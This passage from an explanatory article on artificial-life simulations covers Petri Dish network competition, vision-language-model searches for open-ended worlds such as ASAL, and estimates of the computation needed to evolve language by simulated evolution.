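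Learning can cause a takeover as well as prevent one, depending on the method. From the same saved state, plain gradient descent led to stable territories. Adding momentum, which carries earlier adjustments forward, made the networks take turns dominating, and at a high learning rate it permanently shut one network out. Adam, another learning method, produced sudden bursts in which one network took about 75% of the grid.

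### Searching for worlds with large models

If most settings lead to dull worlds, a computer can search for better settings. Berdica and colleagues evolved a population of 30 Petri Dish worlds for 500 rounds. Every five rounds, altered copies of high-scoring worlds replaced the lowest-scoring quarter. A world scored well if its networks shared and exchanged territory differently from those in an archive of earlier worlds, and if it looked different from the other current worlds, as measured by an image-recognition model.

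The search found spirals, gliders and clusters that sent smaller clusters to colonise distant areas. Several networks always coexisted in worlds that started with seven. The average score fell at first and then rose steadily. Berdica and colleagues take the rise as a sign of open-endedness, but it was to be expected because the search selected worlds for that score. The archive also deletes its oldest entries when it is full, so an old behaviour could count as new again.

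ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life) uses a model trained on images and text. Sakana AI lists three uses: finding simulations that match a description, finding ones that keep producing novelty, and mapping the range of possible simulations. ASAL works on several kinds of world, including Lenia and Conway's Game of Life. It found cellular automata more open-ended than the Game of Life, by ASAL's own measure. To match a description such as "a caterpillar", it turns the words and an image of the simulation into lists of numbers, then adjusts the simulation's settings to make the lists more alike.

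Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, added a second model that uses each result to propose the next target. They ran eight rounds in Lenia from each of nine starting descriptions. Novelty, scored as 1 minus the greatest similarity between a frame and any earlier frame in the same simulation, averaged only about 0.05. When the search aimed only at the latest target, novelty rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 between the first round and the last. When it had to satisfy all the targets so far, the change was 0.002 ± 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero.

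The second model levelled off too. After starting from "a flower", it proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds. It also tended to return to biological themes. For example, it followed "a pepperoni pizza" with "pulsating bioluminescence".

These methods help researchers decide where to look, but they reward results that a model rates as visually different, whether or not the differences help anything survive. *TerraLingua* adds that searches over simulator designs tend to generate interesting behaviour without explaining it.

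### The argument from life on Earth

The main reason for optimism about scale is that evolution on Earth produced language with no designer and no score, so a process of mutation and selection can do it. But this doesn't show that current simulations contain everything that made it possible. *Open-endedness*, a 2017 O'Reilly article, pointed out that people may think they know the ingredients of evolution, yet no algorithm built from them had shown "even a hint" of nature's creativity.

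Even with the right ingredients, the amount of computation needed could be enormous. The best-known estimates come from forecasts of artificial intelligence. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems alive at a typical time perform about 10²⁵ operations per second. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, that comes to about 10⁴¹ operations. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom estimated that repeating the evolution of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second.

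A run of 60,000 networks with 22,000 weights each, lasting two million steps, takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly as many as the largest runs by Bejjani and colleagues. Cotra's figure is about 2 × 10²⁵ times as large. If every equal gain in complexity took eight times the resources, as in Geb, that increase would produce only 28 gains. Geb's trend may not extend nearly so far, but the example shows why the rate at which complexity grows with resources matters more than the size of the next computer.

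The estimates have serious weaknesses, as the range of 13 orders of magnitude in Bostrom's estimate suggests. They could be far too low, because they count brain activity but leave out the bodies, weather and chemistry that a simulation might also have to compute. They could also be far too high, because they include vast numbers of worms and insects that contributed nothing to human language, and an engineer would not have to repeat every dead end.

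Earth's history also cannot show how likely evolution was to produce people, because people could only have evolved on a planet where it did. Standish therefore warns that the rise of complexity on Earth may have been very unlikely. If only one in a billion planets like Earth got as far as language, a simulator should expect to need about a billion attempts, or 10⁵⁰ operations using Cotra's figure for one attempt.

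Starting the simulation at a later stage of evolution would require far less computation. Simulating 100,000 ape-like agents for six million years, with each brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per simulated second, would take about 2 × 10³⁴ operations, millions of times fewer than Cotra's figure. Channon also considers it necessary to build in some of the features that took longest to evolve in nature. But a population that began with the brains, bodies and social lives of apes would show only how language can evolve when almost everything else it needs is already present.
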